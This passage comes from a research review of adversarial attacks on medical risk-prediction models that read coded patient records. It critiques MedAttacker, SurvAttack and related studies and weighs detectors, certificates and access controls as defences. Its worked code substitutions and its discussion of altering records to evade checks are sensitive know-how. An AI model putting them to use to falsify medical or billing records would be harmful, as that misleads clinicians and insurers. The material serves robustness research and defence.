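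The budget explains even less of the difference, since the attacks on the LSTM needed only one or a few changes. The way the studies count success doesn't explain it either. A model that always predicted "no disease" would be right for 75% of the patients in Ye and colleagues' data, so HiTANet was presumably at least that accurate. Dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of correct predictions, instead of by all patients, would then raise the success rate from 23% to at most 31%.

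The main cause is most likely the difference in permitted changes. MedAttacker can only swap codes within a disease category, while the attacks on the LSTM could add any diagnosis to any visit.

The results for PWWS support this explanation. PWWS first measures the effect of every permitted swap on its own. If a single swap were enough to flip the prediction for most patients, PWWS should have found one for most of them, yet it succeeded for only 20% of patients against HiTANet. MedAttacker used a very different search and up to 25 times as many queries, but its success rate was only three percentage points higher. This small difference suggests that the limit is probably the available swaps, not the search method. Both attacks could still miss the same successful changes, such as pairs of codes that matter only in combination.

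But restricting the attacker to related codes doesn't always protect a model. The attack by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues could add or substitute only codes closely related to those already in the record. It could delete codes too, and it could reach every visit and make any number of changes as long as the record stayed similar enough to the original. They measured the damage with the c-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and a completely reversed ranking gives 0. The attack lowered the c-index of one model, CoxCC, from 0.71 to 0.08, while random edits lowered it only to 0.64.

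To get that result, the attacker altered the whole test group, making some patients look more urgent and others less. A modest shift in each score can reverse the order of many pairs, so the result doesn't mean that the predictions flipped for 90% of patients. It does suggest that the category rule limits MedAttacker partly because it is combined with a ban on deletion and a small budget.

A weak search method can produce a low success rate even when the attacker can make unlimited changes. On the LSTM that Wang and colleagues attacked without a cap, random search succeeded for at most a quarter of patients, while FSGS succeeded for nearly all. That difference is as large as the gap in success rates between the capped and uncapped studies.

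MedAttacker's search is probably stronger than the random search, because it makes thousands of draws to find the good swaps among about 850, while the random search drew from 826,000 possible changes.

**The victim model.** The differences between HiTANet, RETAIN and SAnD are large enough to suggest that the model could account for 20 points or more, but nobody ran MedAttacker on the plain LSTM or FSGS on HiTANet. The model's effect may also depend on the search, since a model that looks much more robust than another under a quick attack can be no safer under a thorough one. When Wang and colleagues tried two random positions per round on their three versions of the LSTM, they flipped 6% of the predictions for the roughest model, 10% for the standard one and 45% for the one with only positive parameters, but all three were equally easy to attack with the more thorough FSGS.

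Ye and colleagues' heart failure data has 8,692 distinct codes, about twice as many as the data in the uncapped tests. A larger vocabulary splits diseases more finely, so swapping one code for another in the same category may change the meaning less. Differences in how hospitals and insurers code could matter too, but the published figures don't show whether they help or hinder the attack.

In the capped test, LAVA flipped at most about 12% of RETAIN's predictions. Against the two RETAIN models of Watson and Al Moubayed, it lowered accuracy by 38 and 29 points. Those models predicted other outcomes from different records, so the limits were only one of several differences between the tests. But RETAIN's design and LAVA's search were the same in both, so neither can fully explain such a large gap.

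No study appears to have isolated any of these causes. The permitted changes would be the easiest to test. Researchers could rerun FSGS on the LSTM with every visit open but allow only swaps within the same category. A record of average length would then have about 1,600 possible swaps instead of 826,000 possible changes, so a complete first round would take seconds at the speed Bao and colleagues recorded. If the success rate fell from nearly 100% to around 30%, the category rule would explain most of the gap. If it stayed above 80%, the most likely remaining cause would be the model.

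## Does the altered record still make clinical sense?

Each new code comes from the same disease category as the old one, to keep the altered record believable. Ye and colleagues expect the altered records to still look reasonable to a human reader, but they don't report having anyone check.

An altered record may describe a history that no real patient would have, so a reviewer could reject it. Or it may be believable but describe a patient with a different risk, as when an attacker adds a code for cardiomyopathy. An attacker needs only a believable record, but someone testing a model also needs the patient's real risk to stay about the same.

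The number of changed codes doesn't measure whether a record still makes clinical sense. Replacing 729.5 (pain in limb) with 729.1 (muscle pain) is one change, and so is adding 174.9 (breast cancer). The first hardly alters the patient's history, but a cancer diagnosis implies biopsies, treatment and follow-up visits that the rest of the record doesn't contain. Passing symptoms are also easier to change plausibly than lasting diseases. A sore throat can appear only once, but if an attacker deletes diabetes from one visit out of ten, the other nine still show it.

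### Three substitutions in one patient's record

Ye and colleagues print one patient's record in full, with the three substitutions that lowered HiTANet's heart failure score from 0.70 to 0.33.

| Visit | Codes | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304.01 opioid dependence, 486 pneumonia, 724.2 low back pain | – |
| 2 | 305.00 alcohol abuse, 305.1 tobacco use disorder, 490 bronchitis, 728.88 muscle breakdown, 786.50 chest pain, V14.6 past allergy to a painkiller | 305.00 → 303.93 |
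| 3 | 305.00, 305.1, 728.88, 786.50 | – |
| 4 | 305.00, 305.1, 401.9 hypertension, 486, 728.88, 786.50 | – |
| 5 | 724.2, 496 chronic airway obstruction | 724.2 → 723.8, 496 → 491.8 |
| 6 | 719.40 joint pain, 729.5 pain in limb | – |

The substitute alcohol code, 303.93, means alcohol dependence in remission. According to the *ICD-9-CM Tabular List of Diseases (FY12)*, category 305 covers abuse by people who are not dependent and excludes the dependence codes in 303. The altered history therefore shows a patient in remission from alcohol dependence at visit 2, then abusing alcohol without being dependent at visits 3 and 4. A relapse would normally get another code from 303, such as 303.91 for continuous dependence.

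Visits 2, 3 and 4 also share four codes in the original record, which suggests one illness that took several appointments. If the visits were days apart, a remission recorded at only one of them would look even stranger, but it wouldn't prove tampering, because doctors may describe the same patient's drinking differently. Researchers could count how often the same sequence occurs in unaltered records.

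The swap was possible only because the grouping software that Ye and colleagues used sorts all diagnoses into 285 broad groups. Most groups are clinically uniform, but some combine several less common conditions, so two diagnoses in the same group may not have similar meanings.

Code 723.8 covers neck syndromes that have no code of their own. The altered record shows low back pain at visit 1 and a neck problem at visit 5, which is plausible. But if the visit 5 claim included an X-ray of the lower back, the new diagnosis would no longer match the procedure. The model reads only diagnoses, so the test can't detect such a mismatch.

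Replacing 496 with 491.8, "other chronic bronchitis", is the most natural of the three substitutions, since the patient already had bronchitis at visit 2 and 496 appears nowhere else. According to the Pulmonology Coding Alert, 496 is a general code that coders shouldn't use when bronchitis applies, and they can use a 491 code only if the doctor has specified that the bronchitis is chronic. An auditor with the doctor's notes could therefore still catch the change.

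A clinician would have little reason to halve the estimate of this patient's heart failure risk. The patient has a chronic lung disease in both versions, and neck pain is no more informative about the heart than back pain. Remission from alcohol dependence is a real difference, but years of heavy drinking can damage the heart even if the patient later stops. The example is therefore reasonable evidence that the model is fragile, despite the change in alcohol history.

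Ye and colleagues describe all three original codes as closely related to heart failure, which is fair for alcohol abuse and lung disease but not for low back pain. A large drop in the score from replacing the back pain code alone would therefore be hard to defend medically. Their example would be stronger evidence if they had printed the score after each substitution.

### How SurvAttack chooses its changes

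SurvAttack, the attack by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues on survival models, replaces the count of changes with two checks on their meaning. For each patient, it tries to raise or lower the predicted time to kidney injury as follows:

1. For every code in the record, list its siblings, the codes directly under the same parent in the classification. Diagnoses use ICD-9, and drugs use ATC, which groups medicines by purpose and chemistry.
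2. Keep a sibling s of code c only if Pr(s | c) > 0.75, meaning that more than 75% of the records with c also contain s.
3. Score every possible removal, and every possible addition of a remaining sibling that the patient doesn't already have.
4. Try the changes in order of score, and keep those that move the predicted time in the wanted direction. Before removing a code, also try replacing it with its best remaining sibling, and keep whichever has more effect.
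5. Stop when the prediction reaches its target, or when an addition or replacement would take the record's similarity to the original below 0.90.

The composite score in step 3 is

h = ΔF · e^(λ·SI).

ΔF is the change in predicted time, and SI is the similarity between the original and altered records. An encoder, a neural network, turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. SI is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For an attack that lowers the predicted time, SurvAttack reverses the sign of h before sorting.

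The constant λ sets how much similarity counts. Suppose one change adds 1.2 to the predicted time with a similarity of 0.95, and another adds 1.0 with a similarity of 0.99. The first change ranks higher only if λ is below about 4.6. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues don't report the value they used.

SurvAttack scores the removals and additions only once, before it makes any changes, so, like PWWS, it can miss codes that matter much more in combination.

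### Measuring a reversed ranking

The data cover 77,809 hospital patients, with five visits and an average of 66 codes each. Of these patients, 12,372 developed acute kidney injury. The others are censored, meaning the researchers know only that the injury had not occurred by the end of observation.

Censoring determines which pairs of patients the concordance index, or c-index, can include. Let T be a patient's true time, T̂ the predicted time, and k equal 1 if the injury occurred and 0 if the patient is censored. Then

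C = Σ [I(T̂ᵢ < T̂ⱼ) + 0.5·I(T̂ᵢ = T̂ⱼ)] · I(Tᵢ < Tⱼ) · kᵢ / Σ I(Tᵢ < Tⱼ) · kᵢ,

where the sums run over all pairs and I is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A pair counts only if the patient with the shorter time had the injury. The model gets one point for the right order and half a point for a tie.

Four invented patients show how this works.

| Patient | What happened | Predicted day | Predicted day after attack |
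|---|---|---|---|
| A | Injury on day 2 | 3 | 8 |
| B | Injury on day 5 | 6 | 7 |
| C | Left on day 4 without injury | 5 | 1 |
| D | Left on day 7 without injury | 5.5 | 2 |

The comparable pairs are A–B, A–C, A–D and B–D. B and C aren't comparable, because C might have had an injury on day 4.5 or never. The original predictions get three of the four pairs right, for a c-index of 0.75. Changing only patients C and D lowers it to 0.25, and changing all four lowers it to 0.

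SurvAttack follows the same plan. It makes the censored patients look urgent, then raises the injured patients' predicted times above theirs. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues tested it on 3,549 patients, of whom 565 had the injury and 2,984 were censored. They also ran a test in which every patient had the injury.

| Victim model | All patients, before | All patients, after | Injured only, before | Injured only, after |
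|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.084 | 0.549 | 0.455 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.057 | 0.550 | 0.413 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.060 | 0.517 | 0.393 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.064 | 0.559 | 0.481 |

(For N-MTLR and DeepHit, the published columns appear to be in the wrong order. The table above rearranges them so that the scores before the attack match across tests on the same patients. The drop of 56.47 points that the researchers report for N-MTLR supports this reading.)

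The attack almost completely reversed the ranking of the whole group, but when every patient had the injury, it left the c-index only slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The whole-group result depends mainly on pairs with one injured and one censored patient, because there are up to 1.7 million of these and at most about 159,000 pairs of injured patients. The attack can get most of the mixed pairs wrong by giving censored patients higher risk scores than injured ones, even if the order within each group hardly changes.

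The description of the attack also contains a mistake. As written, the attack processes injured patients from the shortest true time to the longest and gives each a later predicted time than the one before, which would put them in the right order. To reverse the order, the attacker would have to start with the longest time. The scores within this group did fall, so the actual program presumably differs from the description.

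Predicted times became less accurate too. For CoxCC, the average error rose from 1.83 to 3.93.

### What the attacker would have to know

The attack on the whole group assumes that the attacker knows who will develop kidney injury and when. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues argue that an attacker might know which patients are urgent from an early medical opinion or a previous analysis. But the test uses the true outcomes, which neither source would predict perfectly.

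An attacker who doesn't know the outcomes could try to reverse the model's ranking. For CoxCC, a perfect reversal would turn a c-index of 0.711 into 0.289, ignoring ties. Reaching 0.084 requires information the model doesn't have. A researcher with old records knows the outcomes, so the result is better understood as a worst-case test than as a forecast of what a criminal could do.

The attacker also needs access to all five visits in every patient's record. Of the attackers considered earlier, only a database insider or a data vendor has nearly that much access. At the reported average of 18 seconds per patient, altering all 3,549 records would take about 18 hours.

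Altering only the 565 injured patients' records, 16% of the total, would have most of the effect, lowering CoxCC's c-index to 0.149. However, the attacker would need to know which patients' records to alter.

Averaged over the four models, the last visit received 63% of additions, 55% of replacements and about 52% of removals. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues conclude that this visit matters most to the models, but it may receive the most changes simply because it contains the most codes. In their example patient, the last visit held 34 of the 44 codes (77%) but received only seven of the 11 changes (64%). Changes per code would be a fairer measure of how much each visit matters.

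### Does co-occurrence find good substitutes?

The co-occurrence filter stops an attacker from adding type I diabetes to a record that already contains type II. This is sensible for additions, because if most patients with code c also have code s, adding s to a record that contains c makes the record more typical.

For replacements, the same filter can reject the best candidates, since two codes may rarely occur together because they are alternative names for the same illness. For airway obstruction, for example, coders should not use 496 with any code from 491 to 493, according to a note to *2015 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 496*. If coders follow this note, few visits will contain both 496 and 491.8, and a filter based on codes in the same visit would block the most natural swap in MedAttacker's example.

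The filter can also approve poor replacements. Suppose 80% of patients with c also have s. SurvAttack can replace c with s only in a patient who doesn't already have s, and the altered record then contains s without c. That record will look odd if nearly everyone with s also has c, but the filter doesn't check Pr(c | s).

A better test for replacements would be whether the two codes appear alongside the same drugs and other diagnoses. Another option is to have two trained coders work through the same charts and record where they disagree, since codes they confuse would make believable substitutes for each other.

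The published results fit this concern. Four of the five diagnosis codes that SurvAttack replaced most often stand for groups of symptoms, such as breathing or abdominal complaints, that can easily occur together. The most frequently attacked diagnosis codes all have only three characters. If the records contained nothing more detailed, both types of diabetes would share the code 250, and the filter would never be tested on the difference between them.

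Some of the additions are also hard to reconcile with the 0.75 threshold. If three quarters of patients with c also have s, then s must be at least three quarters as common as c. Acute myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is rare, so only a similarly rare sibling could make it available. Yet SurvAttack added it in 5.5% of attacks. Either the program calculates co-occurrence differently from the printed formula, or the percentages measure something else.

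Heart attack was the most frequent addition, appearing in 12.4% of attacks. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research finding that heart attack patients have 2.6 times the usual risk of acute kidney injury, so even a sound model should respond to this addition.

### What does a similarity of 0.90 mean?

The example patient shows how much the similarity limit allows. In a record of 44 codes, SurvAttack removed two codes, replaced four and added five, and lowered the predicted time from 6.03 to 4.32. These edits count as nine changes under the distance defined earlier, but the similarity was still 0.96 (misprinted as 0.96% in the paper). A budget of five codes would have stopped the attack much earlier.

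A similarity of 0.96 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated patients are. A limit of 0.90 permits a large change if unrelated patients typically score 0.85, but it is much stricter if they score 0.20. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues do not report how unrelated patients score.

Another doubt is that the encoder's developers trained it to predict survival, then removed the final prediction layer. It therefore probably learned mainly the differences that affect survival. A change that matters little to that prediction, such as the wrong kind of fracture, might barely affect the similarity score but be obvious to a surgeon. The encoder may be sensitive to a new heart attack, but that change can still pass if the other 65 codes keep the overall score above 0.90.

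An encoder that tracks risk can help test a model. If it tracked risk well and represented two records almost identically, a large difference between the victim model's predictions for them would be suspicious. But the encoder is also a neural network, and an attacker may be able to exploit weaknesses it shares with the victim model.

When the researchers removed similarity from the composite score and ranked changes only by their effect on the prediction, the attack was slightly weaker, with CoxCC's c-index falling to 0.092 instead of 0.084. Like Ye and colleagues, they report no clinician review of the altered records, so it is unknown whether either attack's records would convince a clinician.

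### Writing the medical rules down

An attacker can also follow explicit rules, which a doctor can read and dispute. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) uses such rules to attack a system that chooses each question based on earlier answers and predicts whether a person will die within four years. The data came from 182,630 responses to a US health survey.

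Liu wrote 247 rules of five kinds: limits on measurements, correlations between answers, if-then conditions, consistency over time, and limits based on age and sex. One rule requires a pregnant person to be female and between 15 and 50, and another requires a person with chronic obstructive lung disease to have smoked or been exposed to harmful substances at work. If an altered response breaks a rule, a program looks for a nearby response that satisfies all of them. For example, if the attack marks a man as pregnant, the program changes that answer back and keeps his other altered answers.

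The six white-box attacks succeeded 33% to 65% of the time on average. These averages include attacks that changed values by up to 2.0 on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to turn an 18-year-old into an 85-year-old. Liu acknowledges that people would notice such large changes. With changes of at most 0.1, the success rates were between 18% and 37%. These lower rates are also hard to interpret, because many of the questions have yes-or-no answers and Liu describes no step that rounds a slightly altered "yes" back to a valid answer.

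Liu also reports a 97.6% success rate in generating plausible examples. This means that 41 of 42 experimental settings (six attacks at seven sizes) passed an initial check on the limits. The figure does not measure the share of altered responses that were plausible. After repairs, 40 of the 42 settings satisfied all the rules.

Some rules could not have affected the experiment because they concern blood glucose and blood pressure, which aren't among the model's 50 features. Others check whether the new value is plausible for the patient but ignore how far it has moved from the old one. In one example, an attack lowers a 25-year-old's body mass index from 35 to 18, and the repair raises it to 22.5. That is an ordinary index for a 25-year-old, but so sudden a drop from 35 would still be remarkable. Liu reports no review by clinicians either.

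Rules can also be too strict. Another of Liu's repairs raises a diabetic's glucose from 80 to 140, although effective treatment can bring the reading to normal. Checking the rules against unaltered responses would expose such mistakes, since every real person who breaks a rule is a counterexample.

The ICD-9 code book already supplies many rules for checking coded visits. Checking its exclusion notes would reveal the conflict between 303.93 and 305.00, as well as any visit with both 496 and 491.8. Researchers would have to decide which notes should apply across visits, because a patient's condition can change. They would also need rules for chronic diseases, which shouldn't disappear from a record and then return.

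### Carrying a change through the record

Many models use features calculated from the codes, such as the number of visits in the past year or the time since the last diabetes diagnosis. An attacker who alters a code may also change these features, but cannot set them separately. A test that changes them directly may create a combination that no sequence of visits could produce.

Fraud researchers have dealt with the same problem in card payments. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) let the attacker change only the original transaction, then update every feature that depends on it. If a card's spending in the past hour is 1,200 and the attacker cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the total must become 1,150. The attacker can't raise the day's transaction count from 5 to 12 by editing one payment, because that would require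 seven more payments in the same 24 hours.

The count-based health models described at the start also need their features updated when the record changes. If an attacker backdates a visit by six months, its codes may have to move from the past year's count to the count for the earlier period. Melo and colleagues estimated some updates because recalculating features from millions of transactions was too slow. A patient with 40 visits has far less data, so a test can usually recalculate every feature exactly.

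If an attacker changes a diagnosis from type II diabetes to type I, the prescriptions and laboratory results stay the same, so the record may not show the insulin that most patients with type I need. Melo and colleagues change some related features together, such as latitude and longitude, so that a false location doesn't end up in the ocean. An attack on patient records could likewise change a diagnosis along with the drugs that treat it, though each extra change would count toward the limit on changed codes.

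They also replaced the count of changes with a weighted sum, and set the weights with help from fraud experts. Faking a location has a weight of 4, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a completely different card 49, out of a maximum of 100. They call the values illustrative. For medical records, a similar scale could give more weight to deleting a long-standing diagnosis than to exchanging one vague pain code for another.

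Keeping the record consistent would take more changes than MedAttacker makes in its published example. Alcohol abuse appears in three visits and low back pain in two, so replacing the three chosen codes everywhere would take six changes instead of three, one more than the budget of five. Leaving the back pain at visit 1, where it contradicts nothing, would bring the total down to five.

The attacker would also have to reach visits 3 and 4. If another hospital holds them, the old alcohol codes stay and still conflict with visit 2. Only seven of the 23 codes in this patient's record appear once, so changing any of the others in a single visit leaves the original code elsewhere in the record.

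## What makes a model harder to attack?

Ye and colleagues end their paper by advising defenders to restrict access to patient records and build risk models from Transformers. They support the choice of Transformers by comparing SAnD with RETAIN, but they ignore their own results for HiTANet.

### Do Transformers help?

MedAttacker flipped fewer than 5% of SAnD's predictions for both heart failure and dementia, but 9% of RETAIN's predictions for heart failure and 15% for dementia. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to RETAIN carrying information from one visit to the next, so that an error can grow, while SAnD, a Transformer, processes all visits in parallel. They support this explanation by citing a computer graphics paper on controlling animated characters, and they report no experiment that tests it on patient records.

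Their argument omits kidney disease, for which the attack flipped 12.9% of SAnD's predictions and 8.8% of RETAIN's. Even random substitutions flipped 32 of SAnD's kidney disease predictions, compared with 10 of RETAIN's.

It also omits HiTANet, another Transformer-based model and the easiest target in all three datasets. According to *Recent Advances in Predictive Modeling with Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), HiTANet's attention learns which periods matter for the disease. If it puts most of the weight on a few visits, an attacker needs to change only those. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

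Attacks can also have a low success rate against a poor model. A model that called every patient healthy would be useless, but no change to a record could flip its predictions. Ye and colleagues don't report how accurate each model was before the attack. SAnD may have been harder to attack partly because it gave many patients scores far from the threshold, whether or not those scores were accurate.

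Existing results don't justify choosing a Transformer for its robustness. A fair comparison would train several copies of HiTANet with its Transformer and several with a recurrent network in its place. If the two groups were equally accurate, running the same attack on both would show what the Transformer contributes to robustness.

### Detecting altered records

Most defences tried on patient records leave the risk model unchanged and look for signs of tampering. Several use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on genuine records should rebuild those well and altered ones badly.

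Wang (2022), in *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples*, used this idea in a detector called RADAR. The test used the same hospital measurements as the attack by Sun and colleagues, and a model that also predicts death. RADAR gives the victim model both the submitted record and the rebuilt one, and raises an alarm if any of these is too high:

- the distance between the two records
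- the difference between the model's predictions for them
- the entropy of the prediction for the rebuilt record, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the probability of label i. Entropy is highest when the model finds both labels equally likely.

Wang set the thresholds so that 95% of genuine records passed. The entropy check caught the most attacks. Whenever RADAR raised an alarm, Wang reversed the predicted label, which raised accuracy on altered records above the model's normal accuracy. But this part of the test contained only altered records. If attackers altered 10 records out of 10,000 and RADAR caught them all, it would also flag about 500 genuine ones, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

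Reversing the predictions that RADAR flagged didn't lower accuracy on genuine records, so at least half of those predictions were wrong. A RADAR alarm is therefore better evidence of an unreliable prediction than of tampering.

Wang also designed an attack to evade autoencoder-based detectors. It adds a Gaussian term meant to make altered records follow the distribution of genuine ones. As written, however, the term depends only on the distance between the altered record and its original, so it acts as another penalty on the size of the change. The attack was harder to detect, but it did not use RADAR's own autoencoder or thresholds.

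*Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records* (Razmi, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack designed to evade detectors. It leaves the RETAIN model's prediction alone and changes the model's explanation, the contribution assigned to each measurement, to resemble another patient's. Because detectors check for shifts in the model's output, the attack also keeps that output confident or close to the original. The detector RADAR caught 100% of ordinary attacks on RETAIN but far fewer of these. An attack that has to flip the label is easier to detect, since the original label may return when the detector rebuilds the record, and that change triggers an alert.

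**Denoising.** An autoencoder can also repair a record if the model uses the rebuilt version instead of the submitted one. Razmi and colleagues tested this on 100 samples against their attack on explanations. It protected the explanations better than SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over many noisy copies of the record (here, 50). They didn't attack the denoiser itself. When Wang used RADAR's autoencoder this way against ordinary attacks, accuracy rose by more than 10%, much less than with the detector switched on.

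All these autoencoder tests used measurements, so the results may not hold for codes. An autoencoder will probably rebuild rare codes badly even in unaltered records, so one swapped code might not stand out. A denoiser that replaces unusual codes with common ones could also erase a real diagnosis of a rare disease.

**MATCH**, also from Wang's dissertation, checks whether two kinds of data about the same patient agree. One network predicts readmission within 30 days using the discharge summary, and another predicts it using 90 vital signs and laboratory values from the last 120 hours in hospital. MATCH maps the features that each network extracts into a common space and raises an alarm if they are too far apart.

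Wang attacked the summaries by replacing words and compared MATCH with adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the model's training data. The model was 67.2% accurate without an attack.

| Words the attacker could change | No defence | Adversarial training | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48.3% | 47.1% | 52.2% |
| 8% | 45.0% | 46.4% | 52.3% |
| 16% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 52.5% |

MATCH recovered 45% of the lost accuracy when the attacker could change 16% of the words, but only 21% when the attacker could change 4%. The 4% result is more relevant here because five changed codes are about 3% of an average record. At the 16% level, detecting just over 60% of the altered summaries also meant wrongly flagging about 20% of the genuine ones.

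MATCH assumes that the attacker can't alter the second kind of data. That is reasonable for a billing coder, who can change the diagnoses on a claim but not the laboratory results. An insider who can edit the whole database could change both, and Wang didn't test that kind of attack.

Watson and Al Moubayed use SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, to look for tampering in patient records. They trained a small network to tell the SHAP values of genuine records from those of records altered by LAVA. The network was right 77% of the time on the MIMIC-III data and 81% on the Chinese data.

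A detector trained on examples of one attack may miss another. Watson and Al Moubayed tested only one attack, LAVA, on patient records, but two on chest X-rays. In the X-ray tests, the same kind of detector was at least 99% accurate on the attack it had trained on and between 46% and 58% accurate on the other.

Watson and Al Moubayed's alternative is an autoencoder that learns only from genuine SHAP values. On X-rays, it worked about equally well against both attacks. On patient records, it was 65% to 66% accurate for MIMIC-III and 53% for the Chinese data, below the 67% that an older method achieved on both. They leave for future work the case of an attacker who tries to keep the SHAP values steady.

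None of these tests included an attacker who fully knew the defence and was trying to flip a label. An attacker who could see when the alarm went off could easily adapt MedAttacker to reject any swap that triggered it and try another.

### Proving that no attack exists

A robustness certificate is a proof that no allowed change can flip the prediction:

label(V′) = label(V) for every allowed record V′ with d(V, V′) ≤ ε.

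The first worked example contains a proof that no allowed attack can change the prediction. With visits 1 and 3 open and a budget of one change, the lowest score the attacker could reach was 0.52, above the threshold of 0.50. The proof takes only a few steps because that model adds a fixed amount to the score for each code. We find the best swap for each open code, sort the swaps by how much they lower the score, and subtract the ε largest reductions from the score.

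This shortcut fails for neural networks because the effect of one swap depends on the others. *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* describes the search for the best discrete attack as provably NP-hard even for convex classifiers, a relatively simple class. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem without the computation growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Bao and colleagues liken the task to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. The attacker's budget is the capacity and the swaps are the items, but the value of each swap depends on which others are chosen.

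With small budgets, however, a computer can simply check everything. If n codes are open and each has ten substitutes, the number of records to check, including the original, is

Σ (n choose j) · 10ʲ, for j from 0 to ε.

The table applies this to an average heart failure record from Ye and colleagues' data.

| Open visits | Open codes | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 171 | 13,771 | 643 million |
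| 20 | 85 | 851 | 357,851 | 3.3 trillion |
| All | 164 | 1,641 | 1,338,241 | 93 trillion |

In Bao and colleagues' tests, the greedy search ran at about 120 queries per second. At that speed, proving that a prediction withstands any two code swaps would take two minutes if the attacker can reach four visits, 50 minutes for 20 visits and about three hours for the whole record. Proving the same for five swaps in 20 visits would take about 870 years. Researchers could therefore already certify a sample of patients against one or two swaps, without assuming anything about the model's inner workings.

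There are many more possible changes to consider when an attacker can add codes as well as remove them. If an attacker could switch any of 8,692 codes on or off in any of 20 visits, there would be about 174,000 single changes and 15 billion pairs of changes.

Limiting an attacker to a set number of visits reduces the number of record versions a proof must cover only if the limit specifies which visits the attacker can't change. If the attacker can choose any 20 visits, a proof for five swaps still has to cover all 93 trillion versions.

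A certificate also gives no guarantee if the attacker can exceed the assumed cap. In the worked example, the proof holds for one change in visits 1 and 3. If the attacker can also reach visit 2, one swap there lowers the score to 0.47 and flips the label. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover that altered record, just as a proof about substitutions doesn't cover an added diagnosis.

**Larger budgets** make it impractical to check every possible altered record, so a defender needs a bound on the damage. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that certifying such a bound is NP-hard in general, but report that a greedy search can do it efficiently for classifiers that meet a mild smoothness condition. They apply their method to deep neural networks.

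The earlier guarantee for greedy search can help prove that a label is safe, because it implies that the best possible gain is at most the greedy gain divided by 1 − e^(−γ). Suppose the wrong label has a score of 0.30 and greedy search raises it by 0.10. With γ = 1, no attack within the same budget can raise it by more than 0.16, so the score stays at or below 0.46 and the label is safe. With γ = 0.2, the limit on the increase is 0.55, which is too high to show that the label is safe. The proof is only as reliable as the value of γ, and calculating γ exactly for a large network is a huge combinatorial task.

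Wang's dissertation presents a different method, WordDP, which is designed for text. It replaces the model's prediction with a weighted average of its predictions on randomly altered copies of the input, each with up to L words replaced by synonyms. The result is certified if the top label's average score is more than e^(2κ) times the runner-up's, where κ controls how strongly the average favours copies with predictions close to the original. With two labels and κ = 0.5, the top label needs an average score above 0.73. Because the average comes from a sample, the certificate holds only with high probability.

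Wang tested WordDP on film reviews and news articles. If it were applied to patient records, each prediction would depend partly on diagnoses that the patient never had, which could reduce accuracy and would be hard to explain to a doctor.

### Limiting what the attacker can reach

Restricting who can edit patient records is more useful than restricting their "visibility", as Ye and colleagues recommend. Reading a record helps an attacker choose changes, but making them requires permission to edit the record or to submit an altered copy to the model. Just closing more visits to the attacker did little to stop MedAttacker, so a defender should choose which ones to close.

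The visits that most need protection depend on the model, but several results suggest they are the latest ones. The attacks by Wang and by Razmi and colleagues both concentrated their changes in the last hours of the hospital stay. In the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, the five features that contributed most to the count-based predictions all came from the year before the prediction.

Audits of late edits flag changes made long after a visit, so they protect the older part of the record. They suit Medicare's formula, which ignores the order of visits, and would have flagged the additions that the government alleged in the Kaiser case. But they would miss a false code entered on time at the latest visit through the normal process. A hospital could instead score each patient with and without the newest visit, and have someone check the new codes when the difference is large. Real emergencies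 would also trigger this check, so the hospital would need staff who can respond quickly.

**Rate limits** would slow MedAttacker, but a service should base them on the most efficient attack. At 20 queries per patient per day, MedAttacker could need more than three years, while PWWS, which succeeded almost as often, would need about 47 days. To enforce a per-patient limit, the service would also have to compare the records' contents, because an attacker could submit each version under a new patient number.

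With **coarser scores**, the attacker learns less from each change. In the MedAttacker worked example, the patient's score was 0.62, and the three substitutes for atrial fibrillation gave 0.60, 0.55 and 0.53. If the service reported only bands of 0.10, the first substitute would appear to have no effect, and the attacker couldn't tell the other two apart. But the attacker would still find the best position, because removing atrial fibrillation lowered the score to 0.47, which is two bands down and a larger drop than removing any other code caused. Wider bands would hide more from attackers, but also from doctors who use the score to decide which patient to see first.

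### Do the findings apply to newer models?

Nobody appears to have published a medical-code attack on the count-based learners, pretrained record models or language models that researchers compared in 2025 and 2026. The closest is SurvAttack (Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2024), which targets survival models. The designs of the newer models still suggest where they may be vulnerable.

The count-based models that Gao and colleagues tested reduce each record to 776 counts, one for each of 388 sections of the ICD-10 diagnosis and ATC drug classifications in the past year and another for each in the earlier period. Swapping codes within a section leaves these counts unchanged, so no number of such swaps can change the prediction. This guarantee would cover all three swaps in MedAttacker's published example after translation into ICD-10, because they stay within the sections for substance use,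 back and neck disorders, and chronic lung disease. Some of MedAttacker's other substitutes may cross a section boundary.

An added diagnosis would still raise a count. An attacker could test one addition to each section in both periods with 776 queries, fewer than PWWS needs. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy but not robustness, so it is unknown whether the predictions would flip.

CLMBR, the pretrained Transformer in the same benchmark, reads every code without grouping, so swapping codes within a section changes its input. It turns the record into a list of numbers, which a separate classifier uses to make the prediction. When that classifier consists of decision trees, its score changes in steps and has no useful gradient, which would hinder an attack like LAVA. MedAttacker uses only scores, so it could run unchanged.

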